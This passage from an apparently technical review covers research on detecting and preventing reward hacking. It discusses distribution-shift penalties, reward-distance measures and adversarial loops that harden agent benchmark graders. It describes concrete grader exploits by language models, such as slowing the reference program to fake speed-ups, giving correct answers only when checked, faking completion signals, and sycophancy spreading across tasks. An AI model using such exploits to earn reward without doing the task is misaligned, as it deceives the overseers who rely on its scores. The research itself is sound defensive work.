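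In the diabetes simulator, Pan and colleagues took the cost of treatment as the true objective and the patient's health as the proxy, because a poorer patient may prefer the cheapest treatment. The later paper reversed the two. An expensive treatment that keeps the patient healthy therefore counts as a hack in the earlier paper but a success in the later one.

### How far a policy can safely move

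The policies that hacked the reward had moved into situations that the reference policy rarely reached, where the correlation broke down. Laidlaw and colleagues proved a limit on the damage that such a move can do. If we scale a policy's visit counts so that they add up to 1, we get its visit distribution μ, the share of its time that it spends on each combination of situation and action. The chi-squared divergence measures how far the new distribution is from the reference:

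$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\left(\mu_{\pi}(s,a) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\right)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}$$

Let Δ be the change in average reward per step when we replace the reference policy with the new one, in units of that reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

This follows from splitting the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and an error. Under the reference policy, the error averages zero and has a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²). A new policy can use the error to raise its proxy reward only by visiting situations with a large positive error more often than the reference policy does. The average error can therefore rise by at most its standard deviation times √χ². Any proxy gain beyond this amount must come from the true reward.

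The bound suggests a training objective, which is to maximise the proxy reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\text{proxy}}\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

The penalty is larger when the correlation is weaker. If the right-hand side of the bound is positive, the true reward must have improved, even though nobody has measured it.

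Developers of language models already penalise drift from a reference policy. They usually measure it by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues give two reasons to replace this measure.

Small changes in a policy's actions can add up to a large change in outcome. In the diabetes simulator, a policy gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, and the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. A penalty on differences in which states the two policies visit captures this change in glucose. The paper also proves that almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee a similar bound in general. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one answer, but they differ for agents that act over many steps.

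The other reason is that KL divergence grows slowly when the new policy does something the reference policy rarely does. Suppose the reference policy spends 1% of its time on some behaviour and the new policy spends 50%. The chi-squared divergence is about 24 and the KL divergence about 1.6. If the reference policy spent only 0.01% of its time on that behaviour, the chi-squared divergence would be about 2,500, but the KL divergence would rise only to 3.9. Even after taking the square root, the chi-squared penalty is about ten times larger for the rarer behaviour.

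A program cannot calculate visit distributions directly in a complex environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a discriminator, to tell the two policies' steps apart. They use its output to estimate how much more often the new policy takes each step, and reduce the reward for that step in proportion. Honest failures are usually common under the reference policy, so their reward falls only slightly. A large enough reduction can therefore make an unfamiliar exploit earn less than an honest failure, even if nobody listed the exploit beforehand.

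The table shows the true reward in each environment. Higher is better, and each figure is the median of five runs.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
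| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The chi-squared penalty prevented hacking in all five environments, but its improvement over the reference policy varied widely. It closed about 86% of the gap between the reference policy and an agent trained on the true reward in the diabetes simulator, but only 11% in the epidemic simulator. In the language model, it did only slightly better than the usual KL penalty, and the "true" reward there was a larger reward model, which the researchers found a policy could also hack.

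These figures also assume a well-chosen penalty strength. For each method, the researchers tried several strengths and reported the one that gave the highest true reward. A designer with only a proxy could not choose the strength this way. However, the chi-squared penalty on visits worked well over a wider range of strengths than penalties on actions did.

### Exploits that the reference policy rarely uses

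A proxy can correlate almost perfectly with the true reward and still have a disastrous exploit. Suppose the reference policy takes a certain shortcut on one step in 10,000. The shortcut has a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of −10. On all other steps, the two rewards are identical and equally likely to be +1 or −1. The correlation under the reference policy is 0.993. But a policy that always takes the shortcut gains 2 standard deviations on the proxy and loses about 10 on the true reward.

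The bound allows for this if the designer knows the exact correlation. With these numbers, it permits a loss of about 10 standard deviations. But a designer who estimates the correlation from 1,000 recorded steps has a 90% chance of never seeing the shortcut, and would then measure a perfect correlation. The formula would then set the penalty to zero and wrongly imply that any gain on the proxy is a gain in true reward.

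Pan and colleagues had already found that hacking occurred even where the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated over 30 runs of a policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, note that there is no principled way to choose *r* when the true reward is unknown. Their method trains the policy against the worst reward function that has a given correlation with the proxy. It had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method, but they still had to try several values of *r*.

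If the reference policy never takes a shortcut, the correlation gives no information about that shortcut. In theory, the new policy avoids it because taking it would make the chi-squared penalty infinite. But Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method still went to places the reference policy never visited, because the discriminator had been trained too little to recognise them. Training the discriminator for longer greatly reduced these visits.

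### Comparing two rewards without training

Researchers also use correlations to compare reward functions directly, which avoids the cost of training a policy on each. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced the best-known measure, the EPIC distance. It first converts both rewards to a standard form that removes potential-based shaping, because such shaping does not change which policy is best. It then calculates their correlation ρ over a chosen set of transitions, or steps from one state to the next, and converts it to a distance:

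$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Identical rewards have a distance of 0 and opposite rewards a distance of 1. The paper proves that the distance limits how much return a designer can lose by optimising one reward instead of the other.

The result depends on which transitions the designer includes. The correlation of 0.993 in the shortcut example corresponds to a distance of only 0.06. Giving rare transitions more weight would expose the shortcut, but it can also bring in transitions that could never happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC evaluates learned rewards outside the data they were trained on, where their values are inaccurate. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related problem that a sample may contain only a few of the possible transitions.

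EPIC also treats two rewards as the same if they differ by the same constant at every step. This is safe only if all attempts last equally long, but the attempts in the earlier simulated car example varied in length.

A later family of measures, from *STARC* (2023), has stronger guarantees. A small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for two rewards to rank policies similarly. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), a distance of 0 means nearly the same ranking, 1 means nearly the opposite, and almost all pairs of rewards are close to 0.5. A proxy at 0.4 is therefore only slightly better than an arbitrary one.

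Measuring how far a proxy is from the true reward, however, requires having the true reward. Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (2026), avoid this by using pairs of trajectories in which one is better than the other. They train a policy to imitate the worse trajectories, then improve it in small steps until it behaves like the better ones, which gives them a series of policies whose correct order they know. They run each policy, score it with the candidate reward, and calculate the rank correlation between the known order and the order of the scores. A correlation of 1 means the reward ranks the whole series correctly, and −1 means it reverses the order.

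The method assumes that the better trajectories all come from a single expert who is optimal under the true reward. It can also miss exploits, because the series runs from poor to expert behaviour and need not contain any cheating. For example, a reward for passing tests could rank every policy in the series correctly and still give a higher score to an agent that rewrites the tests.

### When a large improvement looks suspicious

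A penalty for unfamiliar behaviour also discourages unfamiliar behaviour that is good. Suppose the reference policy scores 10 on the proxy, a much better honest policy scores 20 and an exploit scores 30. The honest policy is 5 units from the reference and the exploit is 8. With a penalty of λ per unit of distance, the honest policy beats the reference only if 20 − 5λ is more than 10, so λ must be below 2. It beats the exploit only if 20 − 5λ is more than 30 − 8λ, so λ must be above 3.3. No value of λ satisfies both conditions. If the exploit were 12 units away instead, any λ between about 1.4 and 2 would work.

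Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, checked how often a suitable penalty exists. In four grid worlds, they trained a safe policy, one that hacked the reward and one that used the true reward, then looked for a penalty that would rank the true-reward policy highest. With one method of deriving action probabilities from the trained agents, a suitable penalty existed in every run of one environment and in no run of the other three. With a second method, it existed in at most 60% of the runs in any environment. They calculated these rankings from finished policies, so the results do not depend on how well the penalty works during training.

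Opryshko and colleagues' own method has no reference policy. When the agent encounters an unexpected reward, the method forecasts how the agent would behave if it learned from that experience and if it did not. It keeps the experience only if learning from it would not lower the return that the agent currently predicts. In seven tasks, its agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. But the agent first needs data without hacking to learn what to value. Opryshko and colleagues say the method could fail on a game like CoastRunners, where the agent would learn early to value the points themselves.

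The reference policy can also be updated during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) examines training that periodically replaces the reference with the current policy, which resets the penalty to zero. In theory, *k* such stages should produce the same policy as a single stage with a penalty *k* times weaker. In experiments, the two methods reached about the same proxy reward, but training with resets reached a significantly higher true reward. The risk is that nobody has checked the new reference policies, and the penalty no longer discourages any exploit they have already learned.

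### An alarm based on old logs

Off-policy evaluation lets a company estimate a new policy's reward before anyone uses it, by reweighting detailed records of how the current policy behaves. If the new policy would make a recorded choice twice as often as the current one, that choice gets double weight, and the weights for successive choices multiply. When the two policies differ greatly, a few records carry nearly all the weight and the estimate becomes unreliable. The effective sample size, expressed as a share of the records, measures this problem. By the usual formula it is about 1/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the policies' whole trajectories, so it measures much the same thing as Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty.

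*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* (2026) tested whether a collapse in effective sample size could warn of reward hacking. In Wordle, a player guesses a hidden word and sees a green tile for each letter in the right place and a yellow tile for each correct letter in the wrong place. The author trained a small language model to play with a list of 156 words. The true score rewarded solving the puzzle in few turns, while the main flawed proxy rewarded yellow tiles more than green ones. The proxy still looked reasonable on ordinary play, where its correlation with the true score was 0.67.

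Seven initial attempts to train a hacking policy with GRPO failed. In the early attempts, exploiting the proxy earned only 0.03 to 0.04 more than playing well, and some of the models became better players instead. Summing the proxy over all turns then made long games score higher and raised the exploit's advantage to about 1.2. One model began to extend its games to six turns but had returned to shorter games by the end of training. Removing the KL penalty did not produce a hacking policy either. A flawed reward therefore does not always lead to hacking, even when the exploit earns much more than playing well.

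In the end, the author wrote a script that chased yellow tiles and trained models to copy it. One of these models appeared to hack the reward, as its true score fell by 0.051. But when the author repeated the same training twice, the score changed by −0.002 and +0.002, and the author withdrew the result. In the subtlest remaining case of hacking, the true score fell from the starting model's 0.245 to 0.207 because the new model took longer to finish many games. It also solved 64.5% of its games, up from 53.0%, so it would have looked like an improvement to anyone who tracked only that share.

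The author then compared each new policy with 2,000 recorded games played by a trusted policy that made 15% of its guesses at random. The last column of the table shows how many of each new policy's guesses the trusted policy would almost never make except at random.

| Policy | True score | Effective sample size | Unfamiliar guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless variant | About the same | 64% | 5% |
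| Worse player | Lower | 12% | 12% |
| Much better player | Higher | 3% | 1% |
| Withdrawn candidate | About the same | 0% | 12% |
| Three hackers | Lower | 0% | 15–16% |

The author had set the alarm at 5% in advance. It caught all three hackers, but also went off for the much better player and missed the worse player. For a fairer comparison, the author adjusted the harmless variant until it was about as far from the trusted policy as the subtlest hacker. None of six statistics based on the weights then passed the author's test for detecting hacking rather than distance from the trusted policy.

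The share of unfamiliar guesses separated the policies better. But all the hackers had copied versions of one script, and the withdrawn candidate made many unfamiliar guesses without any loss in true score. The author notes that a hacker that used only familiar guesses might go undetected by this test too. Each result comes from a single training seed. The alarm is more useful for choosing which policies to test directly than for deciding which ones cheat.

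### When no policy deserves trust

All these comparisons can fail if the trusted policy itself cheats. If the trusted policy cheats 1% of the time, a new policy that cheats 50% of the time has a chi-squared divergence from it of about 24. But if the trusted policy already cheats 20% of the time, a new policy that cheats 40% of the time has a divergence of only 0.25, so the penalty hardly affects it. This is a concern with language models, which can game a task without any training on it.

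Laidlaw and colleagues' definition can also miss cheating by a policy that has improved in other ways. Suppose a reference policy honestly solves 30% of its coding tasks, and a new policy honestly solves 35% and cheats on another 30%. If the true reward counts only honest solutions, the new policy does better than the reference, so its cheating is not reward hacking under the definition. A designer who wants to penalise the cheating has to look for it separately.

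For a new task, there may be no good policy to start from. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* shows that a poor reference policy can still be useful if a person compares its behaviour with that of a new policy. The method trains the new policy on the proxy reward, pairs its trajectories with trajectories from the reference policy, and asks the person which trajectory in each pair is better. Where the proxy disagrees with the person, the method learns a correction that mainly lowers the reward for steps in the worse trajectory, then trains the policy again. It does not penalise the new policy for moving away from the reference policy.

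In tests on the traffic, epidemic, diabetes and tomato environments, this method always produced policies that outperformed the reference policy. It still matched or outperformed the alternatives with a randomly initialised network as the reference. However, the researchers simulated the human answers from the true reward, and real people would find some of these trajectories hard to judge. In the diabetes simulator, longer training on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse again.

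## Searching for exploits with an adversary

A comparison with a trusted policy can flag an exploit only once some policy has used it. To find exploits before training, a designer can give an agent, usually a language model, the task and tell it to earn full reward without doing the task. If the agent succeeds, the grader has a flaw that anyone can confirm by running the exploit again, but a failed search shows only that this agent found nothing in the attempts it made.

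Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, searched for exploits in 1,968 command-line tasks from five agent benchmarks. Three leading models, none of which could see the graders' code, earned full reward by cheating on 323 tasks, or 16%.

Many of these tasks had several independent flaws. One task asked for a virtual display that supports three resolutions. Agents passed by installing empty packages with the right names, by running a dummy process that resembled the display software, or by replacing the program that reports the resolutions. Patching one of these exploits leaves the others working, so a designer has to search again after each patch.

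### Reading the reward code first

A program can catch some faults by scanning the reward code before any agent attacks it. *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used such a scan while generating 32,112 training tasks for agents that operate desktop and web applications. For each task, one language model builds a starting state and a solved state, and a second writes the reward code without seeing the first model's scripts. A single model doing both jobs would tend to write a reward that checks how it had built the solved state rather than whether an agent has done the task.

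The scanner looks for six patterns in the reward code:

- a "verified" flag that the code sets to true without computing anything
- a flag with a placeholder value that counts towards the score without a check
- a fixed success score that ignores the state of the computer
- credit for a file merely because it exists
- calls to outside programs, whose output an agent could fake
- a comment that asserts a check the code never makes

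If the scanner finds one, the second model has to rewrite the code. The system also checks that the reward gives 0 for the starting state, which is what an agent that does nothing leaves behind, and 1 for the solved state. It drops any task that still fails after five rounds.

The scan uses almost no resources, but it detects only these six mistakes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that overly loose checks can get through. A reward based only on the final state also cannot distinguish a careful edit from a destructive one that produces the same state. To find faults that appear only in use, the team had a strong model attempt each task and compared the reward with the verdict of another model that looked at the final screen. If the reward and the verdict repeatedly differed, the team sent the reward back for revision.

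### A hacker, a fixer and a solver

Zhong and colleagues' hacker-fixer loop uses language models in three roles. The hacker tries to earn the reward without solving the task, the fixer patches the grader, and the solver checks that an honest solution still passes. Before the loop starts, the solver gets up to four tries at each original task, and the researchers exclude any it never solves.

1. **Attack.** The hacker makes up to three attempts. After a failure, it gets a summary of what it tried and why the grader rejected it.
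2. **Patch.** The fixer studies the successful attack and the grader's code, then changes the tests or the environment to block the exploit. It can also rule that the hacker actually solved the task, in which case it makes no patch.
3. **Validate.** The solver attempts the task honestly under the patched grader. If it passes, the patch stays. If it fails, the program discards the patch, and the fixer tries again in the next round with a record of the failure.

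The next attack targets the patched grader. The loop stops when all three attempts in a round fail, when the fixer has judged three attacks in a row to be honest solutions, or after ten rounds of attack. In the first two cases, the program labels the task "robust".

The hacker in the loop can also read the grader's code, which partly makes up for its weakness. The policy in training would not normally see this code. In KernelBench, a set of tasks about writing fast programs for graphics processors, the reward is the running time of a reference program divided by that of the submission. A hacker that had read this formula raised its score by slowing down the reference program, and the grader reported a speed-up of 93,862 times. None of 49 attackers without the code found this exploit on the same task. The researchers recommend taking the code away for the last two of the ten rounds, so that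 the final attacks resemble the conditions of training.

Fixers working on different tasks can share their patches. The 100 KernelBench tasks in the study all had the same grading code, so a patch for one task usually worked for the others. The final grader for the first task contained patches from 13 other tasks and none from its own.

The loop ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly weak model. The researchers then tested the KernelBench grader with two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, which could not see the grader's code. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded and the share of honest attempts that passed.

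| KernelBench grader | Attacks, Gemini | Attacks, Opus | Honest, Gemini | Honest, Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 61% | 98% | 90% |
| Loop without code access or sharing | 20% | 61% | 98% | 90% |
| Full loop, as it ended | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Full loop, after loosening two checks | 0% | 0% | 98% | 92% |

The researchers also told Gemini 3.1 Pro about 15 published exploits that people and other models had discovered. These succeeded in 62% of attempts against the original grader and none against the final one.

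The second row of the table shows that the "robust" label can be unreliable. The hacker had no access to the grader's code or to other tasks' patches. It gave up after two rounds, and the program labelled the task robust. Opus then cheated exactly as often as it had before the repairs.

The third row shows why the loop needs a solver. To save time on KernelBench, the researchers reran the reference solution after each patch instead of using a model as the solver. The reference solution doesn't use the standard method of loading custom code, which the task's instructions recommend. When the fixer blocked that method along with the exploits, the reference solution kept passing, but the final grader rejected every honest submission. The researchers later showed a fixer one honest solution that had failed, and it loosened the two checks responsible. This worked for the final grader, but the same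 change to the fifth-round grader raised Gemini's attack rate from 0% to 61%, so some of that grader's apparent strength had come from rejecting everything.

These tests also gave the attackers no chance to adapt, because the researchers collected one set of attacks and rescored it against each version of the grader. A policy in training learns from every reward it receives, so it could keep adjusting an exploit that almost works.

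### What patches cost honest work

On Terminal-Bench, a collection of varied command-line tasks, a language model acted as the solver. After the loop had run on 77 of these tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 39% to 17% when it had to invent its own attacks. The success rate of attacks that used published exploits fell only from 50% to 39%, and at least one of eight published exploits still worked on 92% of tasks.

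The share of Gemini's honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%. In one task, an agent had to debug a program that fits a statistical model. Some hackers had faked the signal that the program had finished fitting, so the fixer added a test that compared the program's calculations with a reference. The test caught the fakes but also rejected honest solutions that fitted the model in a slightly different way. The solver had found one honest solution that passed each patched grader, which does not guarantee that all other honest solutions will pass.

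Patches can also introduce new weaknesses. When the hacker could not see the graders' code but tasks still shared patches, published exploits worked in 51% of attempts after the loop, up from 43% before it. The researchers think the patches did not cover those exploits and added scripts that gave the exploits more to interfere with.

Some flaws cannot be fixed by changing the grader. One task asks the agent to erase a file securely by overwriting it several times. Inside the test environment, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so the grader cannot distinguish the two. The designer would have to rebuild the environment or drop the task.

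### Weak hackers against strong attackers

A designer may harden a grader and later use it to train a more capable model. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (October 2026), Zeng, Zhong and colleagues tested whether weak models can harden graders against stronger ones. They ran the hardening loop with GPT-5.6-Luna, or GPT-5.6-Terra for KernelBench, and measured the results with GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

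The revised method differs from the June method in two main ways. Before the loop begins, a program moves the grader into a fresh environment that the agent never touches. Only files on a list are transferred there for grading, which prevents an agent from, for example, replacing the grader's tools. The program drafts the list by running the reference solution and recording which files the solution changes. The fixer can shorten this list as well as patch the grader.

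The other change is a stricter check on patches. A language model first reviews each patch and rejects it if it hides the tests or changes what counts as finishing the task. The program then replays a collection of known honest solutions, all of which must pass. Finally, a solver that has seen neither the reference solution nor the grader's code attempts the task. In one task, to write a program that classifies images, a patch passed all 11 replays but omitted from the list a file that a new honest solution needed. The solver failed, so the fixer added the file.

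The table shows Claude Opus 5's results on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, as percentages of its attempts. Opus carried out the attacks with no help, with a list of published exploits, or with the current grader's code.

| State of the graders | Honest attempts | No help | Published exploits | Grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 95.4 | 99.3 |
| After separation | 94.4 | 30.1 | 18.3 | 96.1 |
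| After 2 rounds | 92.8 | 18.3 | 10.5 | 76.8 |
| After 15 rounds | 91.2 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 |
| After 15 rounds, patches unchecked | 71.2 | 7.5 | 4.9 | 57.5 |
| One repair from a batch of attacks | 93.8 | 24.5 | 15.4 | 83.3 |

Separation provided most of the protection against published exploits, because many of them tamper with software that the grader runs, while the loop provided most of it against an attacker who had read the grader's code. The loop's hacker also needed access to that code. When it had none, Opus, attacking with the code, still succeeded 91.2% of the time after 15 rounds. Dropping the checks on patches reduced attacks somewhat but harmed honest work far more.

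The last row shows a cheaper method, in which a fixer saw up to 15 successful attacks at once and made a single repair. This method left more exploits than the loop did, perhaps partly because less effort went into it. It cost about $0.24 per task, compared with about $1.45 for the loop. On KernelBench, where agents' code has to run inside the grader, the loop cost $4.42 per task. These estimates leave out some calls to judges and reviewers.

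On KernelBench, the finished graders stopped every attack by Sol and Opus that did not use the graders' code. With the code, Opus succeeded in 81% of attempts. On SETA, a collection of automatically generated command-line tasks, Opus succeeded in 35% of attempts without the code and 74% with it, and its honest pass rate fell from 95% to 90%.

The high figures for attackers who have the grader's code matter even if a designer keeps that code secret during training, because many graders are public and a model may have read about them. Models trained by Hu and colleagues, for instance, learned their grader's weaknesses from documents and later exploited them. A policy can also work out some of a grader's rules from the rewards it receives.

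One KernelBench task shows how a loop can end too early. The agent had to write a fast program for averaging a large table of numbers. The hacker first tampered with the reference answers, then copied them, then altered the reference program. Later it returned correct answers when the grader checked them and worthless ones when the grader measured speed. When the fixer checked the timed answers as well, the hacker computed the answer once and reused it. The fixer then supplied new numbers for every run. The next three attacks failed, and the loop labelled the task robust. Opus later beat the grader by moving the work to a processor that the timer did not measure.

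### How much a failed attack proves

Opus could originally cheat without help on 295 tasks across the three collections. After the loop, it failed in all three attempts on 201 of them. That is an improvement, but three attempts are very few. An exploit that works one time in five would fail three times in a row about half the time. If each attempt has the same chance of success, three failures are consistent with a chance as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level.

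A policy gets many more chances to find an exploit in training than an attacker gets in a short test. A three-attempt test would miss an exploit that works in one attempt in a hundred 97% of the time, but the exploit would appear in almost half of the groups of 64 attempts that DeepSeek used with GRPO. This assumes that the policy tries to cheat as often as the attacker does, which an ordinary policy may not. But once GRPO has rewarded an exploit, the policy is likely to use it more often.

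Success rates also depend on the judge that separates exploits from honest solutions, because attackers sometimes solve the task when told to cheat. In Zhong and colleagues' Terminal-Bench tests, a judge classed about 10% of the attacks that earned full reward as legitimate. Their audit looks more reliable, because the researchers checked the first 49 tasks on which the judge had reported a cheat and found no mistakes. But this check could not reveal cheats that the judge had passed as honest. In the October loop, the fixer never receives an exploit that the judge has missed. GPT-5.6-Sol also judged the final attacks, including its own.

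The number of vulnerable tasks is uncertain. Zeng and colleagues report the same number of cheating attempts as the June audit, 3,632, but count 409 vulnerable tasks out of 1,860 instead of 323 out of 1,968. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, they count 47 vulnerable tasks out of 89, while the audit counted 13. They also chose their 102 test tasks because Luna could both solve and hack them, so the results do not show how common flaws are in Terminal-Bench as a whole.

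### Flaws that affect a whole benchmark

The hacker-fixer loop works on one task at a time, but a weakness in the software around the tasks can expose all of them to exploits. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built BenchJack to audit a whole benchmark. They first sorted the causes of past reward hacking cases into eight classes.

| Class of flaw | What goes wrong |
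|---|---|
| No isolation | The agent can change the environment in which the grader runs |
| Answers within reach | The agent can read or download the solutions |
| Running the agent's code | The grader executes code or data that the agent controls |
| Open to persuasion | A model acting as judge obeys instructions hidden in an answer |
| Loose text matching | The right keywords are enough to pass |
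| Gaps in the logic | The grader checks an easier property than the task requires |
| Misplaced trust | The grader relies on results that the agent could have altered |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has more access than the task needs |

BenchJack directs a coding agent through an audit in three stages. The agent first maps how the benchmark runs and where the agent under test can influence the grader. Next it compares the code with the eight classes, using simple scanners for known dangerous patterns. The scanners speed up the work but miss most logic errors. Finally, the agent writes an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official software. The exploit can use only the information and actions that a model would have in a normal test. A perfect score without any work is easier to check than a claim that the code has a flaw.

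The audit covered ten well-known benchmarks and found 219 flaws. On nine of them, BenchJack's exploits earned nearly perfect scores without solving any tasks. Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark, so the number of flaws is a poor measure of how much an agent could gain. On SWE-bench Verified, one short file that the test program loads automatically turned failures into passes.

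Wang and colleagues then added a second coding agent to patch the flaws. After one round of patches, almost all the original exploits stopped working. But when BenchJack attacked the patched benchmarks from scratch, the share of tasks it could hack had fallen by more than half on only four of them: AgentBench, SWE-bench Pro, WebArena and OSWorld. Repeated patching brought the share below 10% on all four within three rounds. It reached 0% on WebArena, which tests web browsing, and OSWorld, which tests desktop computer use.

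The benchmarks where repairs worked well already kept the agent away from the grader, scored answers by fixed rules and read results in a strict format. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still easy to exploit after the first repair. Wang and colleagues attribute this to basic design choices that no code patch can undo, such as running the agent and grader in the same environment. The October results for Terminal-Bench support this explanation, since moving the grader to a separate environment cut Opus's success with published exploits from 95% to 18% before any patching.

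The near-zero figures apply only to the four benchmarks that had already responded to the first patch. Claude Code was both attacker and defender, so a different attacker might find exploits that it missed. The patching loop also has no solver, so a hack rate of zero does not by itself show that honest solutions still pass.

### An adversary for a learned reward model

A reward model learns to predict which of two answers people prefer. It has no test code to patch, and its score alone does not show whether an answer is good or only looks good. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a second network to tell the difference.

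Their method first trains two systems against each other while the reward model stays fixed. A language model, the hacker, learns to write answers that score highly. The auditor, a small classifier, examines the reward model's internal activity as it reads an answer and estimates the probability *A* that the answer is genuine. If the reward model's score is *R*, the hacker trains on

$$R + \lambda \log A$$

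minus a penalty for drifting too far from ordinary language. The logarithm is strongly negative when the auditor is suspicious, so the hacker has to find answers that fool both networks. The auditor in turn learns from the hacker's latest answers and from earlier ones that it failed to catch.

The auditor also needs examples of exploits, but not every high-scoring answer from the hacker is an exploit. Beigi and colleagues select answers that score higher than the one people preferred. The answer's internal representation must also differ from a bad answer's in an unusual direction, where the usual direction runs from the answer people rejected to the one they preferred. The auditor might only have learned to recognise this usual direction, so they tested it on exploits that followed that direction and genuine answers that did not. Its accuracy fell slightly, from 0.82 to 0.79, where guessing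 scores 0.5.

In the second stage, the auditor stays fixed and a new policy trains on the reward

$$R \times A^{\gamma}$$

where γ controls how severely suspicion reduces the reward. In one test, genuine answers and exploits had nearly the same average score from the reward model, 0.91 and 0.89. The auditor gave them average probabilities of 0.89 and 0.21. With γ = 2, an answer at the first value would keep about 79% of its reward and one at the second about 4%.

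The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means exploiting visible tests instead of writing a general solution.

| Measure | Before training | Ordinary reward | With the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Code gaming | 3.8% | 56.9% | 18.4% |
| Problems solved on held-out tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 38.4% |

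The auditor removed most of the extra sycophancy, but code gaming remained almost five times as common as before training. The new reward does not always penalise an exploit. It multiplies a positive score by a small number, which brings the score close to zero but never below it, and an honest failure may score less. The auditor also wrongly flagged 4–7% of genuine answers and missed 5–9% of exploits.

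Beigi and colleagues also tested whether cheating in one area spreads to others. When they trained a hacker only on code gaming, with no reward for flattery or agreement, its sycophancy rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training only on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. Both comparisons use the model before any reinforcement learning as the baseline, so they do not separate the effect of learning to cheat from other effects of the training. The results still suggest that a designer who finds a coding exploit should also test the policy on different kinds of tasks.

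The auditor's ability to detect exploits transferred less well. An auditor trained on sycophancy could recognise padded answers, and vice versa, but accuracy was only 0.55 to 0.62, little better than guessing, when transferring between either of these and code gaming. The method also needs access to a reward model's internal activity, so an outside tester could not use it on a closed system.

### Exploits that are still rare

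The searches so far test whether a model can cheat when asked to, but ordinary training may not teach it the same exploits. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes djinn, a set of programming problems whose graders have 26 types of deliberate weakness, with a secure grader for comparison. Qwen models learned the exploits very slowly in reinforcement learning unless the prompt told them to look for some. Some of the apparent cheating came from honest attempts with bugs that the weak graders missed.

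EleutherAI then trained four models on examples of some exploits and tested them on other types. When asked to cheat, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, each found about 35% of the new exploits. When not asked, GPT-OSS exploited about 25% of cases and Qwen fewer than 5%. Policies can therefore differ widely in how often they would exploit a real flaw that an adversarial search finds.

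A designer would like to know how often the current policy uses an exploit unprompted. If the rate is one in a million, counting cases would take millions of attempts. EleutherAI tried to estimate such rates with importance sampling, which draws attempts from a source that cheats often and then corrects for how unlikely the policy is to produce them.

The method uses the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. EleutherAI trained a copy of the model to produce exploits without any reasoning, then let this copy, the donor, reason again. The first few words of the donor's reasoning often lead towards a cheat, but still sound natural to the original model. EleutherAI put these openings into the original model's reasoning and let it continue. If opening *y* has probability *p*(*y*) under the original model and *q*(*y*) under the donor, the estimated exploit rate from *m* attempts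 is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

where *E*ᵢ is 1 if attempt *i* ends in an exploit and 0 otherwise. An exploit counts for very little if the original model would almost never have started that way.

This formula gives the right answer on average, provided that the donor can produce every opening that the original model can. Individual estimates can still be far too low. Suppose a model plans a cheat in one attempt in a million and always carries it out. In its other attempts it reasons honestly, but in one in a thousand of those it happens to write code that exploits the grader. Its true exploit rate is then about one in a thousand.

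If the donor plans a cheat 99.9% of the time, about 999 openings in a sample of 1,000 are plans to cheat. Each exploit that follows from one has a weight of about one millionth, and together they bring the estimate to about one in a million. The one honest opening has a weight of about 1,000 but probably does not lead to an exploit, so the estimate is usually a thousand times too low. About once in a thousand repetitions, the honest opening does lead to an exploit, and the estimate jumps to about 1.

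EleutherAI's results follow this pattern. The table compares the estimates with rates the group measured by running the model many times without the donor's openings.

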